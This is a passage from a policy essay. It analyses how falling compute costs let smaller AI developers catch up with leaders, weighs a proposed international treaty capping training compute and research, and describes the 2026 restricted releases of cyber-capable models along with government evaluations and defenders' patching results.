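In one comparison, two developers have the same hardware and algorithms, and each starts by spending $1,000 on training. The "meek" developer never raises that budget, while the leader raises its budget 3.57-fold every year. Each year, a dollar buys both of them 3.92 times as much effective compute as the year before. The leader's effective compute therefore grows 3.92 × 3.57, or about 14-fold, a year.

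Both developers are on the scaling law given earlier:

L = A × C^(−0.155) + L0

Here A is 1070 and L0, the floor, is 1.7. The floor is the same for both, so it cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. If C0 is the 10^20 operations that $1,000 buys at the start, the gap after t years is

gap(t) = A × (3.92^t × C0)^(−0.155) − A × (14^t × C0)^(−0.155)

The figures below are calculated from this formula.

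| Years since $1,000 was state of the art | Leader's budget | Meek developer's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

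Each year the meek developer removes about 19% of its remaining loss above the floor, and the leader removes about 34%. They start with the same loss, so the leader pulls ahead at first. After a few years, the leader has so little left to remove that 34% of it is less than 19% of what the meek developer has left. The gap then narrows, although the leader stays ahead.

Setting the rate of change of the gap to zero gives the turning point:

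t = ln[ ln(14) / ln(3.92) ] / (0.155 × ln(3.57)) ≈ 3.3 years

Under this formula, the gap peaks about 3.3 years after a fixed budget was state of the art, whatever the size of the budget. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that $1,000 was state of the art in 2017, which puts the peak for that budget around 2020. By the same formula, a developer that kept its budget at $100 million, the reported upper cost of GPT-4 in 2023, would have been furthest behind around the middle of 2026.

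Gundlach and colleagues claim that even companies that scale up exponentially faster than everyone else will eventually have little advantage in capabilities. The claim does not depend on the last row of the table, which looks absurd because the leader would be spending roughly what the world economy produces in a year. They also modeled a leader whose spending stops growing after five years, and the gap changed little because by then the leader was already on the flat part of the curve.

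### How far the turning point can move

The exponent of 0.155 matters most. It comes from the 2022 Chinchilla study by DeepMind researchers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) also reports a later re-analysis of the same data, which gives 0.178. That would bring the turning point forward to about 2.9 years.

The 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues found a much smaller exponent, 0.057. With that value the formula gives about nine years (Gundlach and colleagues say about ten), and the leaders' advantage would last far longer. Pearce and Song attribute the low figure to small models, an incomplete parameter count, and a formula with no floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, a 2026 paper on training methods, surveys the literature and lists exponents of about 0.05 in nearly every study that fitted a curve without a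 floor. It also describes how OpenAI used a curve with a floor to predict GPT-4's loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. That is good evidence for including the floor, and so for a turning point nearer three years than ten.

Changing the growth rates makes less difference. The same group's newer estimates in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* put the turning point at about 3.5 years if the leader's spending grows threefold a year. Murray's article for MIT's business school, *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, gives roughly five years, but the formula does not produce that figure with the paper's own values.

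A more serious problem is the assumption that a $1,000 run benefits from every algorithmic improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites later work, led by Gundlach himself, that attributes most of the algorithmic gain between 2012 and 2023 to changes that help large runs more. Of a 6,930-fold gain, only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. If the meek developer got only that part, the gap would peak after about 5.3 years, and the developer would then remove about 6% of its remaining loss each year instead of 19%. The gap would still close eventually, but far too slowly to matter for policy.

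### What a gap in loss is worth

This is consistent with the earlier calculation of the lag, in which followers with flat budgets fall further behind by about 0.93 years each year when leaders raise their spending 3.57-fold a year. Both results come from the same curve, on which the leader's advantage in loss shrinks while its lead in time grows. Ten years in, the follower's loss is only 0.09 worse than the leader's, yet it needs another 9.3 years to match the model the leader has at that moment.

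Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much a 0.09 gap in loss matters in two ways. They first translate loss into scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The scores follow an S-shaped curve, so the two developers score about the same at first, then the leader pulls far ahead, and eventually the scores converge again. If a task needs several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer. Most useful work consists of many steps, so this extension favours the leaders more than the headline result does. The size of the gap in these calculations means little, because no model in the data scored above 80%, so the fitted curve stops there.

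Gundlach and colleagues then ask how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts human writing better. The amount grows as the gap in loss shrinks, and they conclude that the models become harder and harder to tell apart. With a 5% chance of error, their formula gives about 13 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) at the peak of the gap, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty. A real user is a much worse judge than an ideal observer, which they allow for with a correction factor. But 220 tokens is one long paragraph, so on these numbers the models are still quite easy to tell apart in principle after two decades.

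### Running a model on a fixed budget

Most people never train an AI model but pay to run one that someone else has trained. Gundlach and colleagues' second model covers these users, and in it the gap closes faster.

The price of a token depends mainly on how many parameters the model has. Cheaper hardware and better methods for running models let a user who pays at most one cent per million tokens use a larger model each year. One such method is distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Gundlach and colleagues infer that the size of model this user can afford grows ninefold a year, based on their slowest estimate of how fast prices fall, which is also ninefold a year.

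Training a larger model efficiently also takes proportionally more text, so training compute grows with the square of the model's size. Ninefold growth in the model size a developer can afford is therefore equivalent to 81-fold growth in training compute. Multiplying by the 2.8-fold yearly gain from better training algorithms gives about 227-fold growth, compared with 14-fold for the leader.

At that rate, a user who today can afford to run only a model with a hundredth of the leader's parameters could run the best available model in a little over three years, and would then have caught up completely. With a fixed training budget, by contrast, the gap in loss keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

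Newer data support one half of this and undermine the other. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on demanding tests falls five- to tenfold a year, so ninefold was near the top of the range. At fivefold, the same user would need almost six years. The paper also found that the price of running the best models rises between three- and eighteenfold a year, because the models are bigger and reason at greater length before they answer. The second model instead implies that the price of running the leader's model should fall about fourfold a year, because that model grows only about 2.2-fold a year in size. But this prediction covers only answers given without long reasoning, and the strongest systems no longer work that way. A user with a fixed budget can now run last year's best model for much less, but may be less able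 than before to afford this year's.

This second kind of catching up, in which users pay to run a leader's model, also threatens compute controls less because the leader sets the terms of use. The leader can refuse a customer or block a request, and a government can hold it to account for doing so. The leader loses this control if it publishes the model's parameters or if someone else distils the model.

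### What the data show

Gundlach and colleagues tested the second model with the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which records the prices and test scores of commercial models. They compared the best model costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens with the best model at any price on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam. The gap had narrowed about as fast as the second model predicts. But exam scores have a maximum, so a leader close to full marks cannot pull away however much its model improves.

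Evidence for the first model is much weaker. Developers rarely disclose their training compute, so Gundlach and colleagues used parameter counts as a rough substitute. These counts are public only for open models, and they are a poor guide to training compute when developers distil a model or train a small one for unusually long. Gundlach and colleagues call the result inconclusive, but it leans against the first model, because the gap between small and large models stayed constant or grew.

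They reply that the gap may be growing only because it is still early. Models with seven billion parameters were state of the art around 2023, so by their estimate the gap should peak around 2027. But the largest gap they observed came in 2023 and 2024, which does not fit their forecast either. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, in its research brief *AI* (2026), describes the evidence as suggestive but sparse. That is fair for the price data but overstates the strength of the training data. The claim that developers with small training budgets catch up rests almost entirely on the mathematics.

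### Where Gundlach and colleagues expect exceptions

The mathematics describes a model learning to imitate a fixed body of human text. As the model grows, fewer rare abilities are left to learn, so returns diminish. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what happens when training has a different aim.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and its developer rewards the attempts that succeed, so the model can learn skills that no human text contains. Synthetic data, which models generate themselves, can also take training beyond what people have written. The floor of 1.7 is irrelevant to both methods because it measures how predictable human writing is. This exception is already large because developers use reinforcement learning to train the reasoning models that score highest on most tests. The scaling law may still describe the first stage of training well,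 but it gives little information about what the later stages add.

Small differences in loss can also come with large differences in ability. Very little human text involves elementary arithmetic, so a model that learns its rules lowers its average loss only slightly but gains a new ability. If dangerous abilities are like arithmetic in this respect, a loss gap of 0.09 could mean that one model has several that the other lacks.

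The last exception is direct competition. A sprinter who is 1% faster wins nearly every race, and a model can look for situations its opponent has never encountered. Gundlach and colleagues accept that a competitor with exponentially growing compute might keep pulling away, at least until both sides approach perfect play. Pilz and colleagues make the same point about financial trading and legal disputes, where a small lead can take most of the reward. Attack and defence in computer security also looks like this kind of contest, and security is one of governments' main concerns.

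In their 2026 follow-up, the same group narrowed the claim further and showed that convergence is guaranteed only for capability measures that have a maximum.

### What they conclude for governance

Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window", the period in which large companies' models are well ahead of those anyone can train. During it, a government can aim rules at a few companies, and those companies can learn to handle powerful models safely before such models are widespread. They add that the same window lets a small group gather power. They also ask whether faster investment might improve safety, since a careful organisation that spent heavily would see new capabilities earlier and have longer to study them. That works only if the careful organisation gets ahead, and nothing in the model makes this likely.

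Lynch and two co-authors think restricting total compute may no longer keep frontier capabilities from spreading after the window closes. Murray quotes Lynch: "You can’t expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long."

The scaling law shows why a compute threshold would become less effective. A model trained with 10^25 operations, the European threshold, has a loss of about 1.84, and one trained with ten times as much compute has a loss of about 1.80, so a developer who stays just below the threshold gives up about 0.04. Chip export limits would also become less effective. Loss has a floor that more compute cannot lower, and if a limit keeps a rival at a tenth of the leader's compute, the rival's loss above that floor is always about 43% higher than the leader's. But the leader's loss above the floor shrinks by a third each year, so the gap in loss soon becomes small,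 even though the rival stays nearly a year behind.

This is a strong argument against using compute controls to permanently deny someone a known capability. It is weaker against using them to spot new capabilities early, because in the model the leader still reaches every level of loss first. Monitoring the largest clusters becomes pointless only if lower levels of loss stop bringing new capabilities, and Gundlach and colleagues' own exceptions are reasons to doubt that this will happen.

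They argue that governments would then have to monitor far more developers or regulate something other than compute, such as data, algorithms and new research breakthroughs. They say little about how a government would control things that people can copy so easily.

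## The case for stopping dangerous models before they become cheap to train

Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks governments could soon lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they later decide to (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). He also thinks that governments trying to hold AI back would probably have to limit research on algorithms as well as compute.

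He builds on a draft treaty that he wrote with three colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. They define superintelligence as AI much smarter than people at every mental task, and they think it could wipe out humanity. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already included a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its own position goes further than most. It describes four ways the world could respond to advanced AI and finds only one without an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, in which countries build an "off switch" for AI development and then probably use it.

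### Why one dangerous model is enough

Pilz and colleagues want governments to watch the leading developers because new dangers appear there first. Barnett worries about the developers that reach the same abilities later. With constant budgets, a developer that spends a tenth as much as the leader reaches a given level of ability about 1.7 years after the leader does. If any model above some fixed level can cause a catastrophe, whoever owns it, then even perfect supervision of the leader would delay the danger by only about 1.7 years.

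Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

Barnett sets quite a low bar for calling a model "catastrophically dangerous". A model qualifies if it can do enormous harm itself, if it can substantially help someone build a model that does, or if someone could modify it to do either. A model that is harmless in itself but can do the work of AI researchers would count. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train such a model, and Barnett admits that nobody can tell exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. He concludes from this uncertainty that governments should act early. A sceptic could conclude the opposite, because a government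 that doesn't know how much compute a dangerous model takes can't show that any particular cap is necessary.

The argument also depends on the capability level at which models become dangerous staying roughly the same while followers catch up. Better defences could raise that level, but Scher and colleagues expect attack to remain far cheaper than defence for at least one technology.

### Why the limits fall on training

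According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips but not every machine with a few.

A trained model is also just a large file. Barnett puts the parameters of the leading open-weight models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers routinely make many copies during training, because they run the model on many chips at once and save it at intervals. A company that trained a dangerous model and then deleted it could not prove to a rival government that no copy survived. Tamper-proof records of the training might not be enough, because someone could still extract the parameters from the hardware, which would be easier for the developer than for an outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If the developer has already published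 the parameters, deleting its own copy does not remove the others.

Governments would then have to control how people use the model. They could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models. Either way, they would have to monitor even very small clusters, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

Barnett overstates the contrast a little, since some kinds of harm need far more copies of a model than a few chips can run. He accepts that if a model becomes dangerous only by reasoning at great length, it might be possible to run it that way only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. His case for acting on training is strongest where one copy in the wrong hands is enough to cause harm, as might be true of a model that gives advice on building a biological weapon.

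### The proposed agreement

Scher and colleagues would classify training runs by the number of operations they use. The times in the last column are for chips running at half their full speed.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed methods | A week to two years |
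| Above 10^24 | Banned | More than two years |

These limits are severe. The ban starts at a tenth of the European threshold for extra duties. DeepSeek's V3 would be over the limit, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that were already over it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further, since a developer could otherwise turn an old model into a much stronger one.

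The agreement has four further parts:

- **Existing chips.** Within 120 days, countries would have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspection. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.
- **New chips.** Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to its data centre.
- **Use of chips.** Inspectors would check that data centres were not training forbidden models. Training needs much faster links between chips than running a model does, so slow cables could allow one and prevent the other. Where inspectors could not be sure, owners would have to switch the chips off.
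- **Research.** Countries would ban or monitor research that makes the caps less effective.

Tracking new chips looks the most practical of these. Scher and colleagues report that TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and that one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest features.

Finding the existing chips would be much harder. Inspectors enforcing the agreement would have to find clusters about 47 times smaller than the threshold in the American export rule of November 2026. Scher and colleagues think governments can probably find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100, and their own limit is 16.

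### How quickly a fixed cap fails

A cap works only while a dangerous model takes more operations to train than the cap allows. If better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given model a-fold every year, the time until they have fallen R-fold is

t = ln(R) / ln(a)

Barnett cites estimates of *a* from 3 to 60. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model takes 10^27 operations to train today, a thousand times the cap.

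| Yearly gain from algorithms | Years until the model fits under the cap of 10^24 | Years until 16 H100s can train it in a week (10^22) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 6-fold | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 | 2.8 |

Progress sometimes comes in sudden jumps that the averages don't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. They also worry that a different approach to AI could need far less compute from the start.

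Governments could lower the cap as algorithms improve. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency with that power, and the head of the technical body in Scher and colleagues' draft could lower the cap immediately for thirty days. But a lower cap is useful only if the largest unmonitored cluster shrinks as fast as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, the limit on that cluster would fall from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. If they improve sixtyfold a year, it would take eight months. After that, inspectors would have to monitor consumer computers. Scher and colleagues do not know whether governments could do this, and they think it would be wrong.

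Barnett rates each threat to future restraint by how easily governments could undo it. He thinks they could reverse a rival's refusal to accept inspections and could, with difficulty, track down chips that had spread too widely. He rates continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse. He gives no separate argument for this rating, but the reason is fairly clear. Inspectors can seize chips, and chips go out of use after a few years anyway, but governments cannot make thousands of people forget a training method they have read about. The rating is less certain for a method that one company has kept secret.

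### Whether a compute cap would slow research too

Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a cap might slow the development of algorithms as well as the training runs. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked for past evidence of this. He listed 36 innovations that Meta used in training Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in training V3, leaving out anything that applied only after the main training run. Where an innovation's original publication gave enough detail, he estimated the total operations its experiments used and the speed of the hardware they ran on.

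Many important ideas took little computation to develop. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations, typically because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Their inventors could check that they worked without training a whole model, although some needed many chips for a short test.

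Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could still have developed under a compute cap. A cap at the number of operations used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have blocked only about half, and so would a cap of eight H100 chips. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight.

Barnett's list is even less encouraging for the treaty he helped write. None of the 36 innovations used as many as 10^24 operations across all its experiments, so a ban on larger training runs would not have blocked any of them. Of the 36, 24 used fewer than 10^22, the level at which the treaty starts to require approval. Barnett found hardware speeds for 23 of the innovations, and 15 of those used hardware within the limit of 16 H100s. To slow research, the treaty would have to rely almost entirely on its rules on research.

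Other features of the study make it hard to say how much a cap would slow progress. Barnett counts only published experiments, which leaves out failures and much of the later testing at large scale, so researchers used more compute than he reports. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. He also counts every innovation equally, however much compute it saved, so half of the innovations may account for much more or much less than half of the progress. The study also omits the secret methods of closed companies.

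The compute used to develop new algorithms is also growing. Excluding innovations that used almost none, Barnett found that the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year. The speed of the hardware used rose about 2.1-fold a year, while the computing speed that a dollar buys rose only about 1.3-fold. If these trends last until 2028, a typical innovation will use 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s, and he thinks a cap at that level might slow progress. But these researchers had plenty of chips, so the number they used is weak evidence of how many they needed.

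Barnett also concludes that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow rival states' work on new algorithms, because those states probably have enough hardware for it already. This supports the earlier assumption that a chip limit does not affect a rival's algorithms.

### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict the research itself. Their list covers better methods of training general-purpose models, more efficient AI chips and new ways of manufacturing them. It also covers methods for spreading a training run over several sites, because these would weaken a limit on cluster size. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. An international body would decide which of the listed research to monitor and which to ban, and states could not fund, publish or teach banned research.

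Scher and colleagues think this is enforceable because few people can do the work. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could interview these people, keep track of where they work, and put auditors in the organisations that worry them most. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. But a broader definition of who matters would cover many more people. About 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and roughly a million work for the main chip companies. Scher and colleagues also admit that a few researchers using common hardware might develop a new approach to AI without anybody noticing.

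Their closest precedent is the U.S. Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional. The comparison is also too favorable to the proposal, because a physicist who knows how to build a bomb still needs scarce uranium or plutonium, while many of the innovations on Barnett's list needed only modest computers.

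Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research, and they accept that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and inspect data centres. But they argue that the present course is worse, because a private company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. That argument will persuade only people who already expect superintelligence fairly soon. A better reply is that if some small models will be dangerous, governments that didn't limit research would eventually have to choose between monitoring everybody's computers and giving up on the cap.

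### What a halt would cost

The agreement would deprive people of any benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues would reduce this loss by letting people run existing models and by allowing exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. The agreement would still stop most of what the leading companies do, and Barnett notes that investors have put large sums into data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving.

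The reply depends on how likely catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that no other industry would tolerate a 10% chance of human extinction, and they cite a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at the top AI conferences. Of those who answered, 38% saw at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing extinction. Most gave a lower figure. A 1% chance would still justify a great deal of caution, but decades without better AI would be harder to defend than if the chance were 10%, especially if better AI would have saved lives through medicine.

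The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes other drawbacks. International restraint tends to concentrate power, and a badly designed version could give authoritarian governments an advantage or provoke a backlash. It could also create an "overhang", in which delayed progress reaches an unprepared society all at once when the limits end. The essay's author still wants the world to be able to restrain AI. Scher and colleagues' draft would reduce the overhang because it restricts algorithm research and allows limits on the number of new chips.

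A government could also prepare now and decide later. Barnett recommends five fairly cheap steps: find out where the chips are, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, develop ways of monitoring chips, follow what new models can do, and talk to rival governments. None of these slows algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then after six years a training run of 10^24 operations could achieve roughly what one of 10^27 achieves today. A government that took all five steps but waited that long to impose a cap on training compute would need to set it far lower to get the same protection.

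### Whether rival states would agree

No state gains much by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop, and that the agreement would give up America's lead in AI. They hope that leaders who understood the danger would change their minds. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Inspectors can count missiles, but Barnett recognises that secret research programmes and military data centres are harder to check, and a state that has neither must still convince its rivals of that.

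Under the draft, a country that suspects another of cheating can request an inspection, and the suspect must open the site within 24 hours. But an executive council must unanimously approve each of these inspections, and its first two members are the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection of its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its intelligence agencies.

Enforcement would start with sanctions and could end, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on data centres. Barnett thinks that leaders worried enough to stop their own companies would probably be willing to follow through. This is plausible against a small country, but much less so against a nuclear power. A member could also withdraw with a year's notice if it first gave up or disabled its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues admit this condition would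 be difficult to enforce. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to build nuclear weapons, and sanctions did not stop it.

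## The case for using the delay to build defences

Scher and colleagues want governments to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. Other researchers share much of their concern but doubt that any government can hold back a capability permanently. They want governments to prepare while only the leading developers have a dangerous capability.

Heim and Pilz call this time the critical period. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls it an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues that policy can aim at a *frontier target*, which is whatever the best models can do at a given moment, or a *fixed-capability target*, which is one particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid. Aiming at a fixed ability means watching more people every year, and eventually anyone with a good gaming computer.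 Toner thinks the danger of terrorists using AI comes from fixed abilities, so trying to keep those abilities from them indefinitely would be invasive and ineffective.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear controls have partly worked because bombs need enriched uranium. Toner asks what would have happened if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept falling, as the compute needed for a given AI ability does. Inspectors would have ended up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

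In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability, taking its existence and current spread as given. They compare it to climate policy, where countries cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that will happen anyway. They want adaptation to complement controls on models and don't claim that it can replace them.

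### From discovery to defence

The plan has a fixed order, and each step uses up some of the delay:

1. A leading developer trains a model and tests it for dangerous abilities.
2. If it finds one, it tells the government and the people most at risk.
3. They work out how somebody could use the ability to do harm, and which measures would prevent that.
4. Defenders put the measures in place and check that they work.
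5. Smaller developers reach the same ability, and anyone who misuses their models achieves less than they would have done before.

Bernardi and colleagues sort the possible measures by when they take effect. The examples below are theirs.

| Measure | Purpose | Cyberattack on power or hospitals | Faked media in an election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make the harmful use harder or riskier | Agreements between states to find and prosecute attackers | Laws against election interference |
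| Defence | Stop the use from succeeding | Finding and fixing software flaws | Tools that trace where a picture came from |
| Remedy | Limit the damage afterwards | Backup power, and practised plans for restarting the grid | Rerunning the vote in extreme cases |

Most of these measures need no advanced AI, and a hospital's backup generator works whichever model the attacker used.

A simple sum shows whether there is enough time:

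time to spare = lag − time to notice − time to act

If budgets stay constant, a developer that spends a tenth as much as the leader reaches the same ability about 20 months later. Suppose the leader needs three months to recognise the ability and warn people, and defenders then need a year to respond. Defenders would finish five months before the second developer catches up. If the leader doesn't test properly and learns about the ability from its customers a year after release, defenders would finish four months too late. If the leader publishes the model's parameters on the first day, there is no delay.

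### What compute controls add

Compute controls help with two of the terms in this sum. One is the time to notice, which they can shorten because a government that requires developers to register large training runs knows in advance where new abilities are most likely to appear. Bernardi and colleagues list knowledge of these runs as the earliest information available, before any test of the finished model. A government that knows about a run can have testers ready when it ends.

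Forecasting can let preparation start even earlier. Toner welcomes AI companies' trials measuring how much their models help people with tasks relevant to biological weapons. In early 2025, OpenAI wrote that its Deep Research system was close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun, before any model clearly had it.

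Chip limits can also lengthen the lag. Halving a follower's compute delays it by about half a year, which would more than double the five-month lag in the example. Toner thinks chip export controls are useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many organisations can build a world-class cluster. She also supports the usual delay in which companies keep their newest models private and comparable open models appear months or years later.

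The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* treats hardening systems as more important than whether adversaries can ever obtain compute. That is right in the long run, but hardening takes time, and chip limits can provide some of that time.

### Software flaws and biological weapons

Whether defenders can use the time well depends on what they are defending against. Researchers call the relative ease of attack and defence the *offence-defence balance*. Pilz and colleagues cite a review of military technologies in which this balance varied widely and some, such as missiles, probably favoured the attacker.

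The leaders' models have a good chance of helping to defend software. A strong model can search a program for flaws that weaker models can't yet find. Once the program's owner fixes a flaw, every user can get the fix at almost no cost, and attackers won't find that flaw in the updated program. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders might keep an advantage even near a performance ceiling, because they have enough chips to run many more copies of a model than an attacker can. But a defensive model may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act in them without waiting for a person, which creates its own risks.

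This approach is less promising in biology. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a weaker model that helps somebody design a toxic agent, for which even a much better model may find no cure. If it did find one, doctors would still have to test the drug, and companies would have to make and distribute it, while people were already falling ill.

Pilz and colleagues therefore fall back on controls over made-to-order DNA and laboratory equipment. A company that makes DNA can check each order against known dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is. These checks don't depend on how the customer got the design, so cheaper training does not weaken them directly. But they need nearly every supplier to take part, because a customer refused by one company can try another. Toner takes the screening rules in Biden's revoked executive order as a model.

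Toner also suggests broad-spectrum antivirals, vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, stocks of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. None of these requires guessing which pathogen an attacker will choose. She says she isn't an expert in biosecurity and offers the list as a sketch.

### The restricted releases of 2026

The first large test of the idea came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. Instead, it gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners.

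About 50 organisations had access at first. In June Anthropic added roughly 150 more, in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools.

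The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had also tested the model, giving the public some evidence beyond the developer's own claims. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. Within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On a separate set of expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%.

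AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In this round, GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few for the difference between two successes and three to mean much.

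The simulated networks in these tests were small, and the model started with access to them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that nobody was monitoring or defending the networks, so the results don't show how either model would do against a well-defended company. The two models completed about 22 of the 32 steps on average with a budget of 100 million tokens, and did worse with smaller budgets. An attacker therefore needs both the model and enough compute to run it at length.

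OpenAI divided access differently in September. It classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber abilities under its own safety rules. Selected organisations got the model first, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This lets ordinary customers use a new model while defenders get a head start with its most dangerous abilities, provided the restrictions on the public version hold.

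The first head start was short. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, but OpenAI soon launched GPT-5.5, which did about as well on AISI's tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5's launch brought no cyber catastrophe, so perhaps Mythos Preview was never so dangerous. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. It is weaker evidence about what happens when anyone can run such a model without restrictions, because OpenAI runs GPT-5.5 on its own servers and can refuse requests. Developers of open-weight models, which trail the leaders on cyber tasks, have no such control once the weights are public.

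### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that its partners, companies that make widely used software, found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In October, Microsoft released more than 1,400 security fixes in a single batch and attributed the number to language models, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). By November, Hackaday put Microsoft's total for the year above 5,100, compared with an average of about 100 a month the year before.

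Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported its findings to their maintainers. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which reproduces them from the company's public page. The November figures come from a later version of that page (Anthropic, 2026).

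| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

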